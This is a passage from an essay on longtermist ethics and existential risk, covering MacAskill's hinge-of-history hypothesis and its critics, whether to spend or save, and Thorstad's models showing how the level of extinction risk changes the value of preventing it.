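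In the second experiment, however, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, which could also be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

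Participants in the experiments read five headlines, which is very different from following years of news coverage, and the public doesn't decide how foundations spend their money. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. People can worry about two problems at once, but a foundation that funds work on one has less money for the other, and a researcher who moves to AI safety has less time for work on bias.

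Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little support in politics or funding for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.) California's governor, for example, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. The paper also cites evidence that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. It accepts that some trade-offs exist, since removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The laws and funding show that present harms still get attention, but not whether they would have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

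## High risk and historical uniqueness

The calculations so far don't rely on any claim about history. But people who think existential risk is high often also say that we live at a uniquely important time, and the two claims are easy to confuse. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acted wisely in the next few centuries.

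William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, calls the claim that we live at the most influential time ever the *hinge of history hypothesis*. He examined it in a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), and then in a paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020). He had noticed that it was popular among longtermists, who think that actions are good or bad mainly because of their effects on the far future. He had the impression that many of them would put the chance that this is the most influential century above 30%. Neither longtermism nor a high risk of extinction implies the hypothesis.

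### What makes a time influential

Suppose you could give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at any time, on condition that she spent it directly and didn't invest it. For MacAskill, the most influential time is the one you would choose. (His unit is a megajoule of stored energy, which could be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.)

The definition combines how pivotal a time is with how much people at that time can do about it. A hunter-gatherer whose choices would shape the whole human future, but who had no way of knowing this, would live at a pivotal time without being influential.

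It also measures how much one more unit of resources would achieve, which can be small even when a great deal is happening. In a comment under the post, Carl Shulman thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than now for one more altruist to work directly on existential risk. Pioneers of computing had already discussed the dangers of AI by then, and hardly anyone was working on them. So the risk could be higher today even if an extra dollar did more good in 1960.

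MacAskill knows of two views that imply our time is the hinge of history. One is the *time of perils* hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom not to, and that the risk will become very low if we get through this period. The other is *value lock-in*, the view that somebody will soon invent a technology that lets whoever is in control maintain their values indefinitely. In the version MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the technology is an AI far more intelligent than people, and either its goals or its controllers' goals would determine the rest of history.

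### Four cases

High risk and historical influence can come apart in either direction.

| What the future holds | Is extinction risk high now? | Is now the most influential time? |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% risk in every century | Yes | No |
| A 10% risk this century and 30% in the next | Yes | Probably not |
| A 10% risk this century and almost none afterwards | Yes | Perhaps |
| Very little extinction risk, but values about to become permanent | No | Perhaps |

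With a risk of 20% in every century, humanity has only about an 11% chance of lasting another thousand years, but people in the next century would face the same danger as we do and have the same reasons to reduce it. Nobody might be left to spend money saved for them, which is a reason to spend it sooner. MacAskill treats that reason as separate from how influential our century is.

If existential risk is 10% this century and 30% in the next, the chance of getting through both is 63%. Suppose a sum of money removes a tenth of the risk in whichever century people spend it. Spending it now raises that chance to 63.7%. Saving it for the next century raises it to 65.7%, nearly four times the improvement, even though there is a 10% chance that nobody survives to use the money. If the sum removed one percentage point of risk in either century, the improvements would be much closer, at 0.7 and 0.9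 points.

A 10% risk this century followed by almost none in later centuries would be a "time of perils". Such a century is influential only if people can reduce the risk. If the whole 10% came from something nobody could affect, it would give no one a reason to spend money this century.

In the fourth case, the greater loss involves no threat to anyone's life. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, gives a hypothetical example in which governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. That government would remove a 1% risk of extinction by bioterrorism, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. Forming it would preserve 95% of the future's expected value, compared with 99% if they refused, so the choice of institutions matters more than the extinction risk.

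Whether such a century has a high *existential* risk depends on how much would be lost. A permanent loss of 5% is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, although over a very long future it could outweigh almost anything else people did that century.

### MacAskill's argument against uniqueness

MacAskill's main argument is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that this is the most influential century and $E$ the evidence that seems to support it. Then

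$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds before looking at the evidence. The one before it, the *Bayes factor*, measures how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis. MacAskill fills in the numbers as follows:

1. Stars will go on forming for about a trillion years, or ten billion centuries. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, it can expect at least a million centuries.
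2. Later centuries have less future left to influence, so he considers only the first tenth of them. If each of those 100,000 centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior probability for ours is 1 in 100,000.
3. If we did live at the most influential time, we would almost certainly see evidence that seemed to say so. If we didn't, we might see such evidence anyway, with a probability of perhaps 1%. The Bayes factor is therefore about 100.
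4. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

The evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 10,000 to reach 1 in 10. For comparison, he says a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around three, on reasonable assumptions. The case for a time of perils or for value lock-in rests on informal arguments about events that haven't happened.

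The 1% in step 3 amounts to assuming that people in only one of the past hundred centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that theirs was the hinge. MacAskill thinks this is generous to the hypothesis. People could have believed they lived at the hinge during the birth of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution or either world war. The paper also cites the Chinese statesman Li Si, who urged his king to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

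MacAskill also calls the hypothesis "fishy", by which he means more than improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but only a striking one, such as every suit in perfect order, should make you suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Believing that you live at the most influential time ever is suspicious in the same way, because an obvious alternative explanation is that you have reasoned badly.

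MacAskill gives several reasons to suspect bad reasoning. The events around us are more vivid than those of the distant past or future. People have also overestimated the dangers of new technologies before, including the bicycle and the train. Finally, some people want the conclusion to be true. MacAskill would like the world to do much more to prevent extinction even if the risk is low, so it would suit him if the public thought the risk was high. He worries that he and others who share this wish may overstate their case without noticing.

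That bias would distort an estimate of the risk as easily as a claim about history. He thinks the possibility of bias is a reason to be careful with both but isn't enough to dismiss either. After allowing for several ways our time is unusual, such as its rapid economic growth, he gave the hinge of history hypothesis a probability of between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt made up.

### Where to start

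The conclusion of this argument depends mostly on the choice of prior. MacAskill compares people instead of centuries, and considers whether we are among the million most influential people who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million, and the evidence would have to multiply the odds by about ten million to reach 1 in 10.

Toby Ord objected to the prior in a long comment under the 2019 post. Some of the events that would make a century pivotal can happen only once. Extinction or a permanent lock-in of values rules out any later event of the same kind, so earlier centuries should get more of the probability. Ord suggested *Laplace's rule of succession*, a standard formula for an event whose rate is unknown. If it hasn't happened in $n$ periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is

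$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives this century a chance of 1 in 2,002. Ord preferred to measure history in human lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by that measure the chance is about 5%.

MacAskill replied that the rule gives silly answers to similar questions. It would give the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. If there were only ever going to be three people, their chances would add up to 75%, although one of them must be the strongest. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later, whereas extinction prevents later extinctions. He also thought that MacAskill's prior ruled out too much. If humanity died out next century, it would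 hardly be surprising for this century or the next to be the most influential. A prior that makes such influence almost impossible therefore seems to make extinction next century almost impossible too, before anyone has examined the evidence about risks such as weapons or viruses.

Ord conceded that Laplace's rule, the prior he proposed, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that no such event would have happened by now when the rule is applied from the start of human history. He thought this counted against the prior but didn't quite rule it out.

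The result depends heavily on the starting point. The table below applies MacAskill's Bayes factor of 100 to several starting points. The fourth comes from *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, by Ben Snodin. It assumes that donors can't pass money on for more than a thousand years, and that one 20-year period within that time will be the right time to spend it.

| Starting point | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
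|---|---|---|
| Among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Most influential of 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 5% |
| The right 20 years out of the next thousand | 1 in 50 | 67% |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 84% |

These are probabilities of different things. Ord's figures are for a pivotal event happening, which people might be unable to influence, and Snodin's is for a good time to spend money. The Bayes factor also wouldn't be 100 for all of them. MacAskill thinks the best reasons for believing our time is special, such as fast growth and life on a single planet, apply about equally to any time in the next few centuries. If so, they give little reason to single out the next 20 years. But the argument justifies a confident "no" only if one is already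 confident about the prior.

### Whether humanity has to survive

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects to how MacAskill states the claim. MacAskill asks whether we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. This assumes that humanity survives, whereas for Parfit that is the very thing in doubt. If we knew the claim was true in MacAskill's form, we would know that extinction wasn't coming soon and would have no reason to hurry to prevent it.

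One could repair the definition by requiring only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. Mogensen shows that the low prior then disappears. If $N$ is the number of centuries still to come, the prior probability that ours is the most influential of them is the average of $1/N$, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of $N$. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance of a million centuries. The average of $N$ is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of 1 in 900,000. But the average of $1/N$ is

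$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10\%.$$

In Mogensen's example, if there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the prior probability that we are among the million most influential people from now on is at least ten trillion times higher than one of MacAskill's figures.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the length of the possible future shows that extinction risk must be low, but it is less help to someone who believes in the time of perils. Nearly all of the 10% in the example comes from the possibility that this century is the last, which would make it the most influential one remaining only because no others would follow. People who believe in the time of perils also think that if we get through, a vast future will follow in which nobody matters as much as we do. MacAskill had already said, in a 2020 correction to his post, that he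 meant to test this claim. Its prior in the example is still about one in a million.

### Whether influence keeps growing

MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on a prior. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium. She also accepted slavery and torture. If she had wanted to help the far future, she would have done better to leave her money to us than to spend it on her own ideas. The same seems true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 or even 1970, who had never heard of nuclear winter. Knowledge should keep improving, so people in the future should make better use of our money than we can.

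The moral half of this argument assumes that people's values improve rather than merely change. A Victorian who wanted the future to reflect Victorian values would have been right to act at once. Snodin is sympathetic to the idea that moral values are only fashions, and that recent societies look better to us because they think more like us.

Mogensen doubts that MacAskill can draw a clear line between spending and investing. Recruiting more altruists counts as investment, while using a church in 1600 to change people's values apparently counts as direct spending. The natural definition of an investment, anything done for the sake of the distant future, would make everything longtermists do an investment.

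He also thinks MacAskill compares the wrong things. Anyone deciding whether to save has to compare spending today with saving today. Even if direct spending has done more good in every century than in the one before, investing may have improved at the same rate, in which case the trend would give us no reason to save.

### How AI changed MacAskill's view

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had moved towards thinking that we live at a special time. Since writing the post, he had been informally comparing two ways of thinking about the future. One assumes that broad trends will continue and that the present is probably unremarkable. The other looks at the mechanisms behind a particular change, such as the exponential spread of a virus. He thought that people who used the second had made better predictions about Covid-19, solar power and AI. He wished he had tracked the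 results more formally, and said that superforecasters didn't share many of his current views.

This is a reasonable reply to the worry about fishiness, because people who have been right about AI are less likely to be reasoning badly about it. The poor record of forecasters who expected slow progress supports him. But predictions that AI will improve quickly are easier to check than predictions that its effects will last for millions of years, and nobody has a track record on predictions of the second kind.

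He also gave a more specific reason to think the next five or ten years are unusual. Investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. Progress towards human-level AI should therefore be faster in this period than in any other decade.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. That would make the period pivotal, but it might also leave people less able to influence it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that human institutions wouldn't speed up to match the technology, and he had warned in his 2020 paper that rapid change ruins long-term plans.

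His recent work puts much less weight on extinction than on other permanent changes. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary from Forethought, the research group where he now works, lists AI-enforced institutions, space settlement and the first immortal beings among the things that could have very lasting effects. In the full paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured by its variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI taking power from people. He isn't confident that these events will happen.

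In a more recent forum comment, MacAskill gave a less than 1% chance that something happens by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that something happens by then that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He thinks humans would usually survive an AI takeover, and that the AI would spread through space whether or not they did. So his view is now close to the fourth case in the table, a century of great influence with little risk that everything ends. None of these figures is a probability that ours is the most influential century ever. A third of the variance is a huge share for one century out of a very long future, but it leaves two-thirds for later. A change nobody can steer also adds nothing to anyone's influence.

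### Spending now or saving for later

The hinge of history hypothesis matters most to longtermists deciding when to spend their money. MacAskill points out that at a 5% real return, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If what matters is the far future, waiting two centuries gives up very little of it, so longtermists have a case for investing unless present opportunities are far better than later ones.

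High risk alone doesn't overturn that case. If the risk in each century is one in six, as Ord estimated for this one, humanity has a 69% chance of surviving for 200 years, which cuts the fund's expected growth from about 17,000-fold to 12,000-fold. Ordinary dangers to the fund have a much larger effect. A 2% chance each year that it is stolen, seized or diverted to another purpose would alone cut the expected growth from about 17,000-fold to about 300-fold. One commenter on the post knew of no reliable way to pass resources on to future centuries.

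The pattern of risk over time could overturn the case for saving. In a time of perils, the saved money would arrive after the danger had passed, and even with 17,000 times as much money, there would be almost no risk left to reduce. If risk were going to rise next century, saving would look much better.

Few people would spend their whole budget on one period. The rule for dividing a budget between causes also applies to periods. Shulman noted that with logarithmic returns, a period ten times as influential as another should get ten times as much money, so the less influential period should still get some. MacAskill found it plausible that longtermists should spend significant sums on the present even if they gave the hypothesis only a 0.1% chance.

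For AI, the choice is now which years to focus on. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, asks when money and work would do most to make AI go well. It considers different dates when AI might take over all AI research. If that happens soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each can do more. A later date would give funds and knowledge time to grow. According to the note, the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, which over ten years would multiply its resources by between 2.6 and 9.3.

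It concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably does the most good if full automation is two to ten years away. It recommends that people who can start immediately focus on the early part of that range and that funders focus on the later part, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in a year or two. These recommendations depend on when full automation will happen and how fast resources can grow before then, not on whether our time is more influential than the year 1600 or 5000.

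### Which claim an advocate needs

The case for governments doing more about pandemics or AI usually doesn't depend on whether our century is historically unique. Neither Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test nor the comparison with a malaria charity gave any weight to future generations. A 20% risk in every century could justify spending on either basis, even though our century would then be no different from any other. People who care mainly about those alive today also have no reason to save money for 200 years, so they don't face the choice between spending now and saving for later that makes uniqueness important.

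An advocate who claims that this century is the most influential, as well as high-risk, also has to compare it with every other century, including ones in which people may have technologies nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a listener is 80% confident that the risk is at least 1%, and thinks that, if so, there is a 10% chance that this is the most influential century. The listener should be 8% confident that both claims are true. If the case for action appears to rest on both, someone who reasonably doubts the second may reject the whole case.

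Some arguments do need the present period to be special. Parfit and Sagan wanted to prevent extinction largely because of the enormous future that might follow, and a high risk that never fell would make such a future very unlikely. Anyone who values survival for that reason has to explain why the danger will pass. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has gone further and argued that this could be the "most important century" for humanity, which is a claim about our place in history that he has to defend directly. His reason is that AI might soon lead to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and is stable enough to keep its character for billions of years.

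Even so, most longtermist arguments don't need the full hinge of history hypothesis. Parfit's claim was about the next few centuries, and MacAskill acknowledges that he tests a bolder one. The longtermist case for spending money now on preventing extinction requires that the risk eventually fall, and that today's opportunities be better than those at any later time the money could realistically reach. Better opportunities in 1960 or a million years from now wouldn't affect that case.

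## Why a higher risk can make prevention less valuable

For the people alive today, reducing the risk of extinction matters more when the risk is higher. If a donor's money removes a fixed share of the risk, doubling the risk doubles the expected lives saved. David Thorstad argues that this can be false for longtermists, who want to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of the future that would follow. If every century is as dangerous as this one, averting a disaster now probably gives humanity only a few more centuries.

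Thorstad first made the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed it in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He criticises two beliefs that many longtermists hold together. These are *existential risk pessimism*, the view that the risk this century is very high, say 20%, and the *astronomical value thesis*, the view that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. In his *Guest Post* for an Oxford ethics blog, Thorstad suggests that people who make alarming predictions to support prevention may have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents".

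### When the risk never changes

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, $v$. The risk of extinction in each century is always $r$, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

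At a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody can reduce the risk in this century only. Getting through this century is worth $v$ for the century itself plus $v(1-r)/r$ for everything after it, which comes to $v/r$. Cutting the risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of getting through by $fr$, so the cut is worth

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

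Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the effort is ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the future it saves is a tenth as long, so the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

If the effort removes a fixed number of percentage points, $d$, it is worth $dv/r$, so a higher risk makes it less valuable. Removing one percentage point is worth half the value of a century if the risk is 2%, but a twentieth if the risk is 20%.

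This is consistent with the calculation for people alive today. A 10% cut in risk is worth $0.1v$ in total at either level of risk, but the total divides differently between generations. At a risk of 20%, this century gains $0.02v$ and later ones gain $0.08v$. At 2%, this century gains $0.002v$ and later ones gain $0.098v$. So the higher risk makes prevention ten times as valuable to a donor who cares only about this century, but no more valuable to one who cares about all centuries equally.

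Reducing a risk can also be cost-effective when the benefit is far from astronomical. In the earlier example, $1 billion removed 1% of an extinction risk. Under constant risk, that reduction is worth a hundredth of a century. If a century holds ten billion lives, the cost is $10 a life, compared with $5,000 for the best charities. The charities would do better only if the $1 billion removed less than one part in 50,000 of the risk. In Thorstad's own, much less favourable illustration, an action that reduces the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

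Thorstad's result is about how much prevention is worth at a given level of risk. It is not a reason to believe that the risk is low, and optimism does not itself make the future longer, though the title of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) could suggest otherwise.

### Better centuries and lasting protection

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people will be alive or their lives will be better. Thorstad considers linear growth, where the $N$th century is worth $N$ times as much as this one, and quadratic growth, where it is worth $N^2$ times as much. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in multiples of the present century's value.

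| Risk in every century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

If the value of each century grows over time, prevention becomes more valuable at every level of risk. But the increase is far larger for someone who thinks risk is low than for someone who thinks it is high, because humanity has to survive for a long time to reach the best centuries.

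This pattern can fail if the value of each century grows exponentially. If the risk is 20% per century and each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, the expected value of the future is infinite. That takes growth of only about 0.2% a year, but the growth has to continue forever. Thorstad thinks this is implausible, and points out that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^{100}$ dollars within 110 centuries.

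Lasting protection also adds less value than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century, from 20% to 18%, would be worth five-ninths of a century. A 90% cut, to 2%, would be worth 45 centuries, but this much larger gain requires people today to control the risks their descendants will face millions of years from now.

### When the risk falls

The result changes completely if the danger is temporary, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. Suppose the risk is $r$ this century and $s$ in every later one. Getting through this century is then worth $v/s$ instead of $v/r$, so cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth

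$$fr \times \frac{v}{s} = \frac{frv}{s}.$$

With $f = 10\%$, $r = 20\%$ and $s = 0.1\%$, the cut is worth 20 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20%, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century.

How much today's risk matters therefore depends on what happens to the risk later and on whether prevention reduces it by a proportion or by a number of percentage points, neither of which a P(doom) figure includes.

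| | Cutting the risk by a fraction $f$ | Cutting it by $d$ percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Same risk in every century** | $fv$: today's risk makes no difference | $dv/r$: a higher risk makes the cut less valuable |
| **Risk falls to $s$ after this century** | $frv/s$: a higher risk makes the cut more valuable | $dv/s$: today's risk makes no difference |

A longtermist who overestimates $r$ tenfold overestimates the value of prevention tenfold in only one of the four cases. In both of the cases where the risk falls, an error in $s$ changes the value by the same factor, and $s$ is much harder to estimate. Raising today's risk $r$ from 10% to 20% doubles the value of cutting it by a given fraction, but lowering the later risk $s$ from 0.1% to 0.001% multiplies that value by 100.

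The danger also has to pass quickly. If it lasts for $N$ centuries, including this one, the cut is worth

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-s)}{s}.$$

The second term is the value of reaching safety, and it shrinks fast as $N$ grows. With the same figures as before, the 10% cut is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts for ten, and 0.1 if it lasts for fifty. *High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

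When the dangerous period is long, a higher estimate of the risk can raise or lower the value of prevention. If the danger lasts for ten centuries, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.9 centuries when the risk is 1% per century, 3.9 when it is 10%, and 0.2 when it is 50%. The value is small when there is little risk to remove, but also when the risk is so high that humanity is unlikely to survive the remaining nine centuries.

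### Reasons to expect a fall

Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so Thorstad thinks the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. He examines three arguments that it will fall.

Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its inventions. Thorstad asks how much that could reduce the risk. Suppose the world's countries united and began to act for everyone. Several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as they do. It might then care twenty times as much about extinction, but the risk would have to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands for the astronomical value thesis to hold.

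Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument better. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. In his model, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let the others pay, and pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

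Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up only a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. An engineered virus or a hostile AI could probably also reach Mars.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that many pessimists find most convincing, that a well-designed AI could protect humanity from every other danger. He says in a footnote that it is too complicated for the paper. A reader of Harris's *Summary* (2023), a short account of the paper, complained that this omission made Thorstad's target a straw man.

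*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) breaks the AI argument into 18 premises. For example, other dangers must not kill everyone before people build a safe AI, and that AI must then be able to remove those dangers and keep them away. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the argument would have a 15% chance of holding. At 80% each, it would have a 2% chance. The premises overlap and some may be unnecessary, so multiplying their probabilities probably gives too low an answer. Bernard doesn't assign probabilities to the premises, but thinks it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, and that anyone relying on it alone should be comfortable acting on a chance below 1%.

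The assumption that risk stays constant also needs justification. Wei Dai, another reader of Harris's summary, asked what could keep the risk at 10% a century forever. Once people have invented nearly everything possible, no new technology will surprise them, and they can build defences against every known danger. The risk would stay high only if some danger had no affordable defence, and Dai gave that a chance of perhaps 20%.

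### Three mistakes in the value of prevention

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to other people's published calculations. He thinks three mistakes have inflated the results by many orders of magnitude.

Reducing the risk in one century saves far fewer lives than reducing the risk over all time by the same amount, unless later centuries are almost perfectly safe. Nick Bostrom considers a future in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, which comes to $10^{16}$ lives. He concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That is right if the reduction applies to the *cumulative* risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in the billion years. But people today mostly affect the risk in their own century, and a catastrophe could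 still happen in a later one. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk per century would have to be below two in a million, about 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. If the risk is 20% in every century, reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 50 lives in expectation, not 100 million.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. This assumption ignores other risks. Someone saved from a plague can still die in a nuclear war, and so can their descendants. Thorstad recalculates the cost of saving one year of life, including these risks. The figures below use one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three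 models, in which the biological risk is between one in 20,000 and one in 7,000 per century.

| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's original estimate | $18–50 |
| Total extinction risk is 20% in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| The spending also reduces biological risk in this century only | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life. Compared with them, his corrections change prevention from an excellent use of money to a very poor one.

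Under constant risk, cutting the biological risk $b$ by a fraction $f$ this century is worth $fvb/r$, so the value depends on biological risk's share of the total, $b/r$. In Ord's table, engineered pandemics make up a fifth of the total risk. With that share, even the least favourable calculation gives about $125 per year of life, close to Thorstad's benchmark. Someone who raises their estimate of pandemic risk should therefore value work on pandemics more, but someone who raises only their estimate of AI risk should value it less. Overestimating every risk by the same factor doesn't affect the value, because the share stays the same.

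**Assuming that people will fill the available space.** William MacAskill pictures the future population as stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. If humanity stays at its present size for 500 million years, five million figures are still to come. But demographers expect the population to start shrinking around the end of this century. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if women go on to have about 1.66 children each, only 20–30 billion more people will ever be born, or two or three figures.

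High-fertility groups might reverse the decline, but Thorstad replies that their birth rates are falling too, and that children often don't share their parents' wish for a large family. He accepts that the projections could be wrong. Even if they are right, the lives lost if humanity went extinct today would total three to five times the present population, so the future would still matter more than the present, though not astronomically more.

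Space settlement would make preventing extinction more valuable, but how much more depends on the speed of expansion. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people start settling the stars a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. On those assumptions, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than a million spent on global health if the long-run risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone moves on to the next star, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%. He leaves out digital minds, which people could design to want to expand, but grants that they could make very large populations more likely.

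### A small chance of a very long future

In a 2022 paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that a hypothesis can be probably false and still dominate the expected value calculation, and he thinks a 1% chance of an enormous future is enough for it to do so.

The falling-risk model shows how much depends on the details. Take someone who is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever and gives a 1% chance that it will fall to $s$ after this century. If $s$ is 0.1%, a 10% cut in today's risk is worth

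$$0.99 \times 0.1v + 0.01 \times 20v \approx 0.3v,$$

which is three times the value under constant risk but hardly astronomical. If $s$ is one in a million, the same cut is worth about 200 centuries. The average later risk is about 19.8% in both cases, so anyone who worked from the average would miss the difference.

More generally, the possibility that risk later falls to $s$ contributes more than the possibility that it stays at today's level, $r$, once the probability that it falls exceeds roughly $s/r$. If today's risk is 20%, this threshold is about one in 200 for a later risk of 0.1%, and one in 200,000 for a later risk of one in a million.

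*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons for a much higher credence than that. An official British review of climate economics assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the lower rate.

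The critique also separates continuing dangers, such as nuclear war, from dangers that pass if people survive them once, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. If only one danger passes, the value of prevention rises little. For example, if the AI risk in Ord's table disappeared after this century and the other risks continued at about 9%, a 10% cut in this century's total risk would be worth about 0.19 centuries instead of 0.1. The case for a vast future depends on something removing the other dangers as well, and the critique puts the chance of that at 5–10%.

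A gradual decline in risk might also be enough to make the expected future long. One of Chappell's readers objected that a long future requires absurdly confident predictions of safety in distant centuries, then withdrew the objection after working through the mathematics. The risk in the $N$th century only has to fall in proportion to $1/N$ for the expected length of the future to be infinite.

Although the total value is infinite, it grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risk is $1/(N+4)$, which starts at 20% and falls to 1% after 95 centuries, the next million centuries are together worth about 49 times the present one. Over that period, a 10% cut in today's risk is worth 1.2 times the present century. If the value of each century also grows in a straight line, as in Thorstad's linear version, the same cut is worth about 100,000 times the present century. Falling risk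 and growing value together increase the value of prevention far more than either does alone.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

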